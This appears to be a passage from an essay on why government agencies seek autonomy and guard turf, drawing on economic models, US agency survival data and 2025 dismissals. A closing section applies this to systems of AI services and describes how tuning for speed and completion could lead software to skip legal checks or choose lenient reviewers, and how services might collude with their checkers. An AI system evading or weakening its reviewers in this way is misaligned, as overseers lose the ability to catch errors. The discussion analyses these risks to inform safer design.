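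One more unit of effort raises her output by one unit and the employers' estimate of her talent by w. If she values next year's pay at 90 percent of this year's, that is worth 0.9w to her. Let an effort of *a* cost her a²/2, so that a little more effort costs *a* per unit. She stops where the cost reaches the gain:

a = 0.9w

If talent and noise have equal variances, w is 0.5 and her effort is 0.45. If noise has four times the variance of talent, w is 0.2 and her effort falls to 0.18. Both figures are below the efficient effort of 1, at which the burden on her of a further unit equals the value of what it produces.

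The official's effort doesn't mislead employers about her talent, because they expect an effort of 0.45 and subtract it from her output. But she still has to work that hard, since they would take a lower output as a lack of talent.

The incentive also fades with time. In a three-year career with equal variances, an extra unit of output in the first year raises the estimate of her talent by half a unit after one year and by a third of a unit after two. Her effort in the first year is therefore 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.72. It falls to 0.30 in the second year and to zero in the third, because her career then ends. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu 2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's mathematics but leaves the results qualitatively the same.

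India's elite civil service offers a test of this prediction. It promotes by seniority and has a fixed retirement age, so people who join late can't reach the top posts. Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues found in "The Glittering Prizes" (2020) that people who dealt with these late entrants considered them less effective than other officers, and that the government suspended them more often. The gap narrowed when the government raised the retirement age, which would not have changed the officers' ability. This suggests that the gap wasn't only due to late entrants being less able.

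Holmström concluded that career motives can do harm as well as good. They help an employer only if what raises a person's value in the job market is also what the employer needs.

### Clear and vague missions

Wilson thought executives avoid unfamiliar tasks because these divide the staff. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998) extend Holmström's model to officials with several tasks and find that multiple missions weaken the incentive to work. This is another reason to keep an agency's mission narrow, and it would hold even if new tasks did not divide the staff.

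In the worked example, suppose that the official now has two tasks, that her talent helps equally with both, and that outsiders see only the total. Talent then counts twice in the total, and its share of the variance rises to two-thirds. Outsiders credit two-thirds of any surprise to talent but halve the result, because one more unit of talent would have produced two more units of output. An extra unit of effort therefore raises their estimate of her talent by a third instead of a half, and her total effort falls from 0.45 to 0.30.

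Matters are worse if an agency's mission is fuzzy, meaning that outsiders don't know which goals it is pursuing. Wilson described the US immigration service as having to find and expel illegal immigrants without breaking up families, violating civil rights or depriving employers of cheap labour. If it expels few people one year, outsiders can't tell whether its director is incompetent or decided to spare families. This uncertainty has the same effect as more noise, which reduced effort to 0.18 in the example.

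Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that agencies with multiple missions receive less autonomy, so officials who value autonomy have a reason to want a clear mission. But the model doesn't show that they want the stronger incentive to work that comes with it. If civil service rules fix an official's pay, a vague mission gives her an easier life and an excuse for poor results. She would prefer clear results only if she thought she was more able than her employers realize, and in Holmström's model she knows no more about her ability than they do. The theory therefore better explains why overseers should keep missions narrow than why officials resist additions.

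Tirole (1994) points out in *The Internal Organization of Government* that career concerns don't determine which mission officials pursue, because rational officials could pursue any of several. Suppose newspapers judge the restaurant inspectorate by the number of kitchens it closes. Its director gets no credit for teaching cooks to wash their hands, so she orders closures instead, and closures then do reveal how good she is at her job. If the newspapers had counted food poisoning cases, she might have chosen to teach the cooks.

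This helps explain why some agencies now accept tasks that Wilson would have told them to refuse. Tirole (2022), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, observes that central banks, competition authorities and courts increasingly treat climate change as part of their work. He doubts that a central bank has the staff to check companies' claims about their emissions. An agency that takes on a new mission without new resources may also neglect its main one, especially if politicians care more about the new one. He says he doesn't know whether these agencies want to look responsible, build empires or make up for governments' failure to act. If they want to look responsible, career concerns would broaden their missions, because officials look good by helping with whatever the public currently worries about.

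### Avoiding complaints

An official can protect her reputation by working harder or by avoiding decisions in which people would notice a mistake. A manager in Britain's National Health Service told a researcher that after nearly 20 years he had no intention of making a mistake that someone could criticize. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) cites this remark and models regulators who think the same way. The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from the economist George Hilton, who suggested in 1972 that regulators pacify companies in the hope of getting a job with them. Laws have since largely prevented such moves, so the regulators in Leaver's model want to impress other employers or earn the respect of their profession.

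In the model, an electricity company's costs have either risen or fallen, and only the company knows which. The regulator should open a review to reduce prices if costs have fallen and do nothing if they have risen. An abler regulator has more accurate evidence about costs. She wants to make the right decision, but she also wants her peers to think well of her. The company tells her that it will publicize any unjustified review and stay quiet if she leaves prices alone.

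Suppose that an able regulator's evidence is right 90 percent of the time and a less able one's 60 percent. Her peers initially see a 50 percent chance that she is able, and they assume that she follows her evidence. What they believe afterwards depends on what they learn:

- If she opens a review and it proves right, the chance rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.
- If the review proves wrong, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20 percent.
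- If she does nothing, they learn nothing, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

When the evidence calls for a review, an able regulator who opens one can expect her peers' estimate of her to average 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 percent. A less able regulator can expect only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 percent, so doing nothing is better for her reputation. If she cares enough about her reputation, she will sometimes ignore her evidence.

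She won't ignore her evidence every time. If less able regulators never opened reviews, peers would take any review as proof of ability, and a less able regulator would gain by opening one. With these numbers, she opens a review at least 87 percent of the times her evidence calls for one, however much she cares about her reputation, so the bias can be real but small.

In the model, regulators are lenient because companies complain about strictness. At the FDA, the same motive leads to caution because the public notices bad approvals. Leaver suggests helping consumers publicize unjustified leniency. If peers heard about it as well as about unjustified reviews, a less able regulator could no longer hide her mistakes by being lenient and might as well follow her evidence.

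Leaver tested the model on US state utility commissions, whose members serve fixed terms. A commissioner with a short term will soon need another job, so she should worry more about her reputation and open fewer reviews when costs fall. Capture theory predicts the opposite, because a long term gives a company and a commissioner time to build a corrupt relationship.

The data cover 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. A company's chance of facing a review in a given year was about 6 percentage points higher under commissions with six-year terms than under those with five-year terms. The difference was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. This fits the squawk model and contradicts capture. However, the records don't consistently show who requested a review, and companies request reviews to raise prices. Leaver therefore also looked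 at prices and found that household electricity was 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper for each additional year of term.

She put the saving at about $20 per household a year. That seems too high, because it assumes a household used nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly three times what a typical American home used at the time. Six or seven dollars is more plausible.

Experience could also explain the result, since commissioners who serve longer may learn how to run reviews. But when eleven states shortened commissioners' terms, reviews dropped immediately, before the commissioners could have lost any experience. This is good evidence against the experience explanation, although eleven states is a small sample and other reforms may have happened at the same time.

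Another study of utility commissioners, *Oust the Louse*, found that electricity prices appeared to fall after a commissioner was forced out. This seems to contradict the finding that insecure jobs make regulators lenient, but both could be true if the threat of removal makes most commissioners more timid while actual removals get rid of the worst ones.

### Workers who believe in the job

Many doctors, teachers and soldiers care about the result of their work as well as their pay. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, ask how an employer should treat such people. In their model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort *e* is the probability that it succeeds. Exerting that effort is as bad for her as losing e²/2 in pay. The employer can't observe her effort but can pay a bonus for success. Her effort then equals the bonus plus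 the value she places on success itself.

If she has no better offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between its own valuation of success and hers. Suppose the employer values success at 0.5:

| Worker | Value she places on success | Best bonus | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about pay | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Would prefer a different mission | 0.1 | 0.20 | 30% |
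| Shares the agency's mission | 0.3 | 0.10 | 40% |

People who share an agency's mission do better work for smaller bonuses than others do, so the agency has good reason to hire them and they have reason to apply.

Matching workers to missions becomes a problem when politicians change the mission. Suppose a new government gives the agency a mission that its committed worker values at only 0.1. If civil service rules keep her bonus at 0.10, the chance of success falls from 40 to 20 percent, below the 25 percent the agency could get from someone who cares only about pay. Besley and Ghatak warn that staff in public agencies can lose motivation after a change of regime, and that matching also makes organizations conservative. Matching gives staff a reason to want autonomy even if no one's career is at stake, because a politician who can redefine the mission can take away part of what they work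 for.

In "Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations" (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu tested whether officials perform worse under a president they oppose politically. They used US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 and voter registrations to compare the same procurement officers under presidents of different parties. Cost overruns were about 8 percent higher when the president came from the party the officer opposed. Differences in ability between officers can't explain this, since each officer was compared under both parties. But party is only a rough guide to whether someone agrees with an agency's mission, and buying office equipment probably involves less conviction than enforcing environmental law.

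### Bias and discretion

Canice Prendergast argued in "The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats" (2007) that overseers may even do better with officials who disagree with them, because biased officials may work harder. Suppose the public wants caseworkers to weigh the needs of benefit claimants against the cost to taxpayers. A caseworker who weighs them exactly as the public does may not care enough about any one claim to track down a missing medical record. One who sympathizes strongly with claimants will find it, though she will also approve some doubtful claims. In other jobs, such as tax inspection, an official who is hostile to the people she deals with may investigate harder.

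Prendergast also saw a danger in recruitment. A tax office may attract people who hate evasion and people who would like to let evaders off, while those who don't care either way look for work elsewhere. If the office can't tell the first two groups apart, it will hire some of the people it least wants.

In "Slackers and Zealots" (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty explain why a legislature might give biased officials discretion. Suppose the city council doesn't know how quickly restaurant kitchens deteriorate. It would want one visit a year if they deteriorate slowly and seven if quickly, and it considers the two equally likely. Its loss is the square of the difference between the number of visits it gets and the number it would want if it knew the facts. If the council decides for itself, it chooses four visits and loses 3² = 9.

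The director could find out by doing a study, but the time and trouble would count as a loss of 5 to her. She is stricter than the council and always wants two more visits than it does. If the council fixes the number at four, the study is useless to her and she won't do it. If the council lets her decide, the study reduces her expected loss from 9 to 0, so it is worth doing. She then orders three or nine visits, depending on what she finds, and the council loses 2² = 4 instead of 9.

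The council gains from letting her decide even though she uses her freedom to get something it doesn't want. A director who cared nothing about food safety would not do the study in either case. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can't have officials who are both expert and neutral, because only those who care about policy will become experts in return for discretion. Such officials also need secure jobs, since their knowledge of one programme may be of little use elsewhere.

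"The Allocation of Authority in Organizations" (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) studied 600 government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, to test what officials do with greater freedom. Some received more authority over purchases, some a bonus for good performance, and some both. More authority alone cut the prices they paid by 9 percent without lowering quality. Bonuses had little effect unless the officer's monitor approved purchases promptly.

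The officers used their freedom well without being paid to, as one would expect if they cared about their work. But the savings were largest where monitors had been delaying approvals until the end of the financial year, so part of the gain came from avoiding those delays. An officer with no sense of mission might also have paid less once she could buy on time.

### Career officials under Reagan

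Under Ronald Reagan, officials' career interests conflicted with their agencies' missions in several agencies. His administration filled posts well below cabinet level with people who shared his views. At the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, applicants for political posts faced ideological tests. The president's budget office sometimes told agencies exactly how much money they would get. Officials who had spent their careers enforcing pollution or civil rights law now had superiors who wanted less enforcement.

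Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, interviewed senior career officials at the Civil Rights Division, the Environmental Protection Agency, the highway safety agency and the Food and Nutrition Service, which ran food stamps. Earlier scholars had expected career officials to use their expertise and their allies in Congress to resist presidential control. Golden argues that the officials neither fully obeyed nor fully resisted, and that presidents can control the bureaucracy within limits.

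Neither careers nor missions fully explain the differences between the agencies. Golden describes the Food and Nutrition Service as a case of limited opportunity and limited resistance, and the civil rights staff as lawyers who love to argue. She attributes officials' behaviour to how appointees managed them, their agency's history and circumstances, the norms of their profession, and their beliefs about their role. An official may carry out a policy she dislikes because she thinks an elected president is entitled to decide, a motive that none of the models includes.

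Obeying could also have been safer for officials who wanted a promotion, and they may prefer to tell an interviewer that they were doing their duty. Holmström's model suggests comparing older and younger officials. Those close to retirement have little career left to protect, so if they obeyed as readily as younger colleagues, duty would be the better explanation. The officials who most minded obeying may also have left before anyone could interview them.

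### Taking away one motive at a time

If a city gave its restaurant inspectors jobs for life at equal pay and barred them from taking other jobs, they would lose most of their reason to compete for personal credit, and so one reason to guard turf. In Holmström's model, if two directors share a task and outsiders see only the joint result, the weight w that outsiders put on the result when judging either director's ability falls from a half to a third. An able director with a career to make wants the task to herself, while a weak one may prefer to share it. Neither would care whether she shared it if the result could not affect her future.

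Some of the caution that Leaver describes would disappear too, although people without ambition can still hate criticism from colleagues. But inspectors who wanted to prevent food poisoning would still ask for discretion, resist a merger with a department that cared more about permits, and cultivate doctors and journalists who might defend their programme. Careers therefore explain much of the competition for credit but less of the demand for autonomy. The promotion rules in the Goldwater-Nichols Act support this, since they moved officers into joint posts without ending the services' attachment to their own roles.

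If the inspectors were instead ambitious but indifferent to food safety, they would still want a good name, a clear mission and sole credit for their successes. But they would take on the street vendors if this led to promotion, let the council fix the number of visits, and leave the study of kitchens undone. They would defend the inspectorate's reputation only while it helped their own. None of them would risk a senior post to resist an order, as John Mumma did at the Forest Service. An agency staffed this way might protect its autonomy when that served somebody's career, but nobody in it would give up money or advancement for independence.

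## Insulation from political control and the survival of agencies

An agency can be independent even if nobody in it would give up anything for independence, because its founders may have insulated it, meaning they shielded it by law from political control. In that case, we can infer from its independence what the founders feared, but little about what its officials want.

### Four ways to shield an agency

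Suppose the city council expects the next mayor to go easy on restaurant owners. It can protect the inspectorate in four ways:

- It can give the director a fixed term of six years, so that she is still in office when the mayor arrives.
- It can forbid the mayor to dismiss her except for misconduct.
- It can replace her with a board of five members, at most three of them from one party.
- It can pay for the inspectorate out of licence fees, so that the mayor can't threaten its budget.

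These devices work best together. A mayor who can dismiss a board's members at will can direct the board almost as easily as an agency run by one person. Fixed terms also expire, which lets presidents gain control through new appointments. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast finding that this took about two years on average at the National Labor Relations Board.

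Congress uses most of these devices sparingly. Lewis counted 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. Only 14 percent had heads with fixed terms, 5 percent had limits on how many appointees could come from one party, and 9 percent were exempt from the usual review of budget requests by the president's budget office. Congress created 42 percent by law, and the executive branch created the rest by its own orders or plans, which a later president can reverse more easily.

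### Why politicians tie their successors' hands

The political scientist Terry Moe explained these devices in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). A coalition in power knows it may lose the next election. The groups that support it will value a new policy less if the other side can soon undo it, so the coalition builds an agency that its successors will find hard to direct. The same rules also bind the coalition and can slow the agency's work. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of old student notes, he concluded that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective".

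Suppose an agency is worth 10 a year to its founding party when that party controls it, and nothing when its opponents do. Insulation would make it worth 7 a year whoever governs. The founding party should insulate the agency if it expects to govern half the time, because 7 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5, but not if it expects to govern 80 percent of the time, because 0.8 × 10 = 8. Moe's argument therefore applies mainly to politicians who expect to lose power. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, De Figueiredo (2002) similarly criticizes earlier theories for ignoring differences in the strategic position of a policy's creators.

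In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate the country's waterways. "Transportation should be no political football," he told the Senate. His reasons were unrelated to what the commission wanted; about a decade earlier, it had repeatedly asked Congress to take work away from it.

Officials may want protection too. Johnson and Libecap argue that the president and Congress both accepted civil service rules that limit their influence over career officials, because each feared that the other would exploit those officials. Federal employees' unions then helped to shape the rules. In 1978 one union fought to keep this protection by opposing President Carter's plan to give supervisors more power over pay.

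A new majority can repeal insulation just as it can repeal a policy, but insulation can last partly because passing any law in the United States is difficult. Lewis adds that an agency shielded from presidents will stay closer to what Congress wants, and that the median member of Congress's views change more slowly than the president's. Congress therefore has less reason to close such an agency. Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume this link.

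### How often agencies end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. About 15 percent of the 1923 group had gone. If the yearly risk r was constant, then:

(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.85, so r is about 0.3 percent.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked agencies from their creation. Of 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59 percent, although the article prints 62) had ended by the close of 1997. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the yearly risk of termination was 251/6,550, or 3.8 percent.

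| Study | Agencies | Share that ended | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Those that existed in 1923, traced to 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 founded between 1946 and 1997 | 59% | 3.8% |

At Kaufman's rate 85 percent of agencies survive for fifty years, and at Lewis's rate only 14 percent do. Most of the gap probably comes from how they chose their agencies. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. Many of the agencies on his 1923 list had already outlived others founded at the same time. He also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, and these may be safer than other agencies.

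Lewis's rate is high partly because he counted an agency as ended if it lost its name and its functions changed, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, four narcotics agencies ended, yet the government was doing more about drugs than before. In 1995 Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission but set up a new board to do its remaining work. Congress also eliminated the Bureau of Mines that year, but in that case most of the bureau's functions ended too. Lewis's rate therefore overstates how often the government stops doing something, although Kaufman's figure is too low to use for new agencies.

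A change of party was one of the main dangers to an agency's survival. The risk of termination rose by about 67 percent when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. This supports Moe's premise that founders have reason to fear their successors.

### Which designs last

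*Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (Lewis, 2003) examines how politicians use insulation to lock in their policies. In his 2004 article Lewis tested whether it works, with a statistical model of how long agencies live. The model allows for an agency's function, whether it was meant to be temporary, and the politics at its founding. Its coefficients imply the following effects:

| Feature | Typical lifetime compared with a similar agency without it |
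|---|---|
| Created by law | 1.6 times as long |
| Head or members with fixed terms | 1.5 times |
| Limits on appointees from one party | 3.2 times |
| Exempt from normal presidential budget review | 4.1 times |
| Governed by a board | 0.5 times |

A board lasts half as long as an agency with a single head if its members have no other protection, but about two and a half times as long if they have fixed terms and must come from both parties.

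Fixed terms and party limits don't make an agency legally harder to abolish, so if they lengthen its life, this supports Lewis's view that Congress is content with agencies that presidents can't direct. But the evidence that fixed terms lengthen an agency's life is statistically weak, and only 23 agencies had party limits. Lewis also couldn't measure how much support each agency had from the groups it served, and an industry powerful enough to obtain an independent board may also be powerful enough to keep it open, whatever its design.

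### Risk and age

Anthony Downs thought that agencies grow safer with age because they build up allies. Theories of insulation imply that they grow less safe, since founders protect a new agency well but their coalition later falls apart. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected the risk of being closed to start near zero, rise and then fall. In their model, politicians can't tell at first whether an agency is competent and loyal. They learn from rare failures, and they wait for several before closing an agency because closure is costly and hard to undo.

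Suppose a good agency has a scandal once every ten years on average and a bad one every two years, and politicians initially consider both equally likely. After t years and n scandals, the odds that the agency is bad are:

5ⁿ × e^(−0.4t)

Each scandal multiplies the odds that an agency is bad by five, and each year lowers them by a third. Suppose politicians close an agency only if they are at least 85 percent sure that it is bad. One scandal is never enough, because even on the first day it makes them only 83 percent sure. Two scandals by the end of the third year make them 88 percent sure, so they close the agency. After ten years without a scandal, two in quick succession make them only 31 percent sure. A good record protects an agency in this model even if nobody there cares about its reputation.

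Carpenter and Lewis tested the prediction on 398 agencies, leaving out temporary ones. The risk of termination started low, peaked when agencies were about five years old and then mostly declined. A second peak at 28 years may be due to chance, since few agencies in the data had reached that age. The pattern remained when they controlled for changes in the party in power, so the collapse of founding coalitions is a less likely explanation.

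They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the government's deficit was high. This is surprising, because politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. But when an agency closes, the government has to pay for severance, relocation and new arrangements for work the law still requires. When Republicans tried to abolish the Energy Department in the 1990s, its secretary cited an earlier official estimate that abolition would save only $3.5 million.

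### Agencies that seem to have sought protection

If insulated agencies last longer, they will become common among older agencies even if nobody in them wanted insulation. Suppose a legislature founds 100 agencies. It insulates 20 of them, which then face a yearly risk of 1 percent, and the other 80 face a risk of 5 percent. After fifty years, the expected numbers still open are:

Insulated: 20 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 12

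Others: 80 × 0.95⁵⁰ = 6

The share of agencies that are insulated has grown from a fifth to two-thirds, so someone who studied only the 18 survivors might conclude that agencies seek independence. The average risk of closure has fallen from 4.2 to 2.4 percent a year, although no single agency has become safer. Selection may therefore explain some of the decline in risk that Carpenter and Lewis found, but not the rise before it. The same reasoning would apply to esteem if overseers closed the agencies they thought least of.

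For selection to work in this way, agencies must differ in some trait that affects their survival. Lewis's figures show that insulation is such a trait. The evidence for reputation is weaker, because Carpenter and Lewis predicted that closures would soon follow visible failures but did not test this.

Agencies must also keep the trait for a long time. Legal features usually last, but some agencies became exempt from budget review only some time after they were created, and Lewis couldn't tell which ones. Agencies that survive longer have more chances to gain this exemption, so long survival may be a cause of it as well as a result. Reputations change faster, as the FDA's did in the early 2000s.

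Finally, selection can change the mix of agencies only if enough of them end. At Lewis's rate, half of any group is gone after about 18 years, so selection could have a substantial effect. At Kaufman's rate, that would take more than 200 years, and even if every closure fell on an agency without insulation, the insulated share in the example would rise only from 20 to 23 percent in fifty years. Selection could therefore have shaped the population of agencies founded since 1946, but it can have had little effect on the old bureaus inside departments.

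Selection probably affects agencies' aims less than it affects their legal structures, because people often outlast their agency. When the National Biological Service ended, most of its staff moved to the Geological Survey, and they could take their view of the work with them. Selection also can't explain why people campaign for protection before they have it, as the Marines did in 1947 and Gifford Pinchot did for his forestry bureau.

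### Survival without influence

Insulation can reduce an agency's influence. Drezner's (2000) *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy* distinguishes between agencies that survive and agencies that thrive. An agency survives if it keeps its founding ideas after its patrons leave office, and it thrives if government policy comes to match those ideas. Drezner expected insulated agencies to survive without thriving. An agency embedded in a larger organization is more likely to lose its ideas, but if it keeps them, it can spread them to the rest of the organization.

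The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to poor countries, had its own budget and recruited its own staff. President Nixon wanted to get rid of it quietly. Between 1966 and 1976, its funding fell by more than half after inflation, and the number of volunteers and trainees fell from about 15,600 to 5,800. In 1971 Nixon merged it into a new agency and took away its name. A later head of that agency made the staff attend courses on why their methods were outdated, but surveys before and after found no real change in their views. Yet the Peace Corps had little effect on the rest of American aid, which in the 1960s did not go mainly to the poorest countries.

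The State Department's human rights bureau, created in 1977, had about twenty staff and relied on career diplomats. Other bureaus withheld cables from it, and diplomats avoided working there because it damaged their chances of promotion. It achieved little under President Carter, although he supported its aims. President Reagan's appointees then dropped economic rights, such as the right to food, from its definition of human rights, and afterward its influence grew. Several statistical studies found that American aid was more closely related to a country's human rights record under Reagan than under Carter. One likely reason is the annual report on each country, which required embassies to assign someone to meet local activists and write about abuses.

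Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the second has other explanations. Reagan's appointees were better at office politics than their predecessor, and the narrower definition suited his campaign against communist governments. But if Drezner is right, the agencies that last will tend to be the insulated ones. They would appear to prefer autonomy to influence, even if their founders had hoped for both.

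### The closures and dismissals of 2025

In January 2025 Republicans took control of the presidency and both houses of Congress. Lewis's evidence suggests that this is a dangerous time for agencies founded when Democrats controlled both branches, including the Federal Trade Commission (1914), the foreign aid agency USAID (1961) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2010). All three had survived full Republican control before, so a change of party can't fully explain what followed.

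USAID had little insulation. A 1998 law recognized it as a separate agency, but the president could dismiss its head at any time. Lewis notes that it had survived an effort to eliminate it in 2001. In early 2025 the administration froze foreign aid, put most of the staff on leave and cancelled more than 80 percent of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over the rest on 1 July. Moe's argument relies on the difficulty of passing a law to abolish an agency, but that difficulty did not protect USAID, because the administration dismantled it without such a law.

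Most people who benefited from USAID's work lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. PEPFAR, a programme that pays for HIV treatment, had supporters in both parties, including religious conservatives. In July senators removed a $400 million cut to it from a bill that cancelled about $9 billion of other spending. This fits Carpenter's view that an agency needs friends inside the majority party. But PEPFAR had also suffered from the freeze, and the senators protected only the programme. USAID, which had run much of it, was gone.

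Congress insulated the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from political control by giving its director a five-year term, allowing the president to dismiss the director only for cause, and funding the bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director, and the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and declined to request the bureau's next payment. Independent funding had protected the bureau from a hostile Congress, but it depended on the director requesting the money. That summer Congress cut the maximum payment by nearly half.

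Courts blocked Vought's attempt to dismiss most of the staff, and the bureau still existed at the end of 2025. It would count as a survivor in Lewis's data. Carpenter and Lewis knew that politicians can leave an agency in place but make it ineffective, but left such cases out because they were rare.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had nearly every device that Lewis studied. Its five members serve seven-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and the law allows the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit on dismissal in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members without claiming any of these grounds. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, won in the lower courts, but in September the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered *Trump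 v. Slaughter*. In December it heard arguments on whether to overturn the 1935 decision. Because of the September order, the limit on dismissal could not keep her in office during the dispute. The party limit did not help either, because it doesn't require the president to appoint anyone from the other party.

The Supreme Court has given the Federal Reserve more protection. In May 2025 it allowed Trump to remove members of two other boards for the time being, but suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case because of its structure and history. When he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, that August, the Court left her in office while it considered her case. The Federal Reserve's reputation may have helped, since investors around the world watch for signs that politicians are setting interest rates. But Trump had accused Cook of mortgage fraud and claimed to be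 dismissing her for cause, which he had not done with Slaughter. The Court could therefore treat the two cases differently on legal grounds, regardless of the agencies' reputations.

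## Autonomy and turf in systems built from AI services

Suppose a city gives its contract work to a system of AI services, each with its own bounded task. The services have no careers or sense of mission, so if they act as though they are seeking autonomy or guarding turf, the most likely causes are the needs of their tasks and the city's selection of which services to keep.

### Drexler's argument

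*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a system of highly capable AI agents need not act as one powerful agent with goals of its own, although many writers on advanced AI have assumed that any such system will. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and it would have no further goal if it were far more intelligent. Pursuing self-preservation and resources helps a system that is trying to shape the future, but it wastes a translation system's computing time, so developers can remove these behaviors when they tune the system for its task.

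Combining such services doesn't produce a single agent either. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one. Services can compete for a task or criticize each other's work, and a client who distrusts one can ask its competitor. Drexler also thought developers could easily prevent collusion between a service and its checkers by using many different checkers with no memory of earlier cases. No service has to make itself more capable, because improving services is another bounded task, done separately by developers and other services.

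Drexler accepts that systems built from AI services may appear to have aims. Software that does useful work without disrupting itself tends to stay in use, and a service that people value attracts more resources. To an outside observer, services would seem to preserve themselves and acquire resources, although none had planned to do either. Drexler calls such patterns tropisms and compares them with the behaviour of an economy, which has no will. They are aims in the same sense as an agency's aims, because they are patterns of conduct with a cause, and here much of the cause is selection. He also warns that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for more study of when this happens.

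In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, Drexler writes that developers choose the settings, designs and training methods that make a model good at its tasks. They don't choose models for their ability to keep themselves running, and a single system may now consist of dozens of models that start when needed and stop when they are done. Drexler compares this with the breeding of dogs and cattle, which made animals more useful to people and less able to survive in the wild. The comparison supports his view on survival instincts but is less reassuring about turf, because breeders get the trait they measure, even if they need a different one.

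### Long tasks and competition

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything, but he doubted that the services would stay bounded.

Some work is hard to divide among services. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split this work between one service that understands and another that writes. If many services need the same abilities, it may also be cheaper to build one system that has them all. Developers have since moved partway toward such a system, and a single language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. But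 they also give such a model narrow roles by changing its instructions, so a general model can still provide bounded services.

Competition could also bring back an agent. A chief executive who can't improve on the strategy that one AI service proposes, or on the way another carries it out, only slows them down. A firm that removes her may leave the combined system with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition among companies and among militaries already puts AI systems under natural selection, according to *the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

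Finally, Ngo expected that someone would need a service to coordinate all the others. It would have to understand the world broadly and might have to carry out a very long-term plan. He guessed that Drexler would reply that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, they disagree about whether a divided coordinator could perform well enough to compete with an undivided one.

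Task length matters for autonomy because longer tasks require more resources and permissions. A service that checks one contract needs only the file and a minute of computing time, while one that runs a building project needs to keep its budget, its permission to operate and its authority over other services until the project ends. Suppose each request for approval has a 2 percent chance of ending the project. A project with 3 requests then has a 94 percent chance of surviving them all, compared with 13 percent for a project with 100 requests (0.98¹⁰⁰). If developers score the service on finished projects, a plan that avoids approvals has a small advantage when there are 3 requests and a much larger one when there are 100.

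### Routes with fewer approvals

Short tasks can lose their approval steps too, if developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose the city's services draft 100 contracts, 20 of them with a serious error. A strict legal check catches 15 of these and sends them back too late for them to meet the deadline.

| Route | Delivered on time | Hours per contract | Delivered with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
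| No legal check | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Strict legal check | 85 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose also that software chooses the route and the developers tune it only for speed and completion. It tries both routes, scores better on both measures without the check, and soon hardly uses the check. This can happen simply because the software repeats whatever scored well, without anything in it treating reviewers as a nuisance. To someone reading the logs, though, it would look like a system slowly freeing itself from its reviewers, as an agency might.

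The developers can remove this pressure by counting a contract as complete only once the legal check has accepted it. The route without a check then scores 0, and the route with one scores 85. But if the software can also choose the reviewer, tuning would push it towards a lenient one. A check that catches only 5 of the 20 errors would let 95 contracts through, so the route using it would score higher than the one using the strict check. The developers therefore have to choose the reviewer themselves, just as a city council shouldn't let its restaurant inspectorate pick its own auditor.

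All this is an inference from the scoring rules. To test it, researchers would have to tune a system on speed and completion and count its approvals over time. Neither of the two closest studies did this.

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a system in which a Composer drafts a document, a Corroborator checks its claims against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. A draft goes forward only if both reviewers accept it, so success includes passing review. The software blocks the Critic's access to the sources, so the Critic can't break the rule as a human reviewer might.

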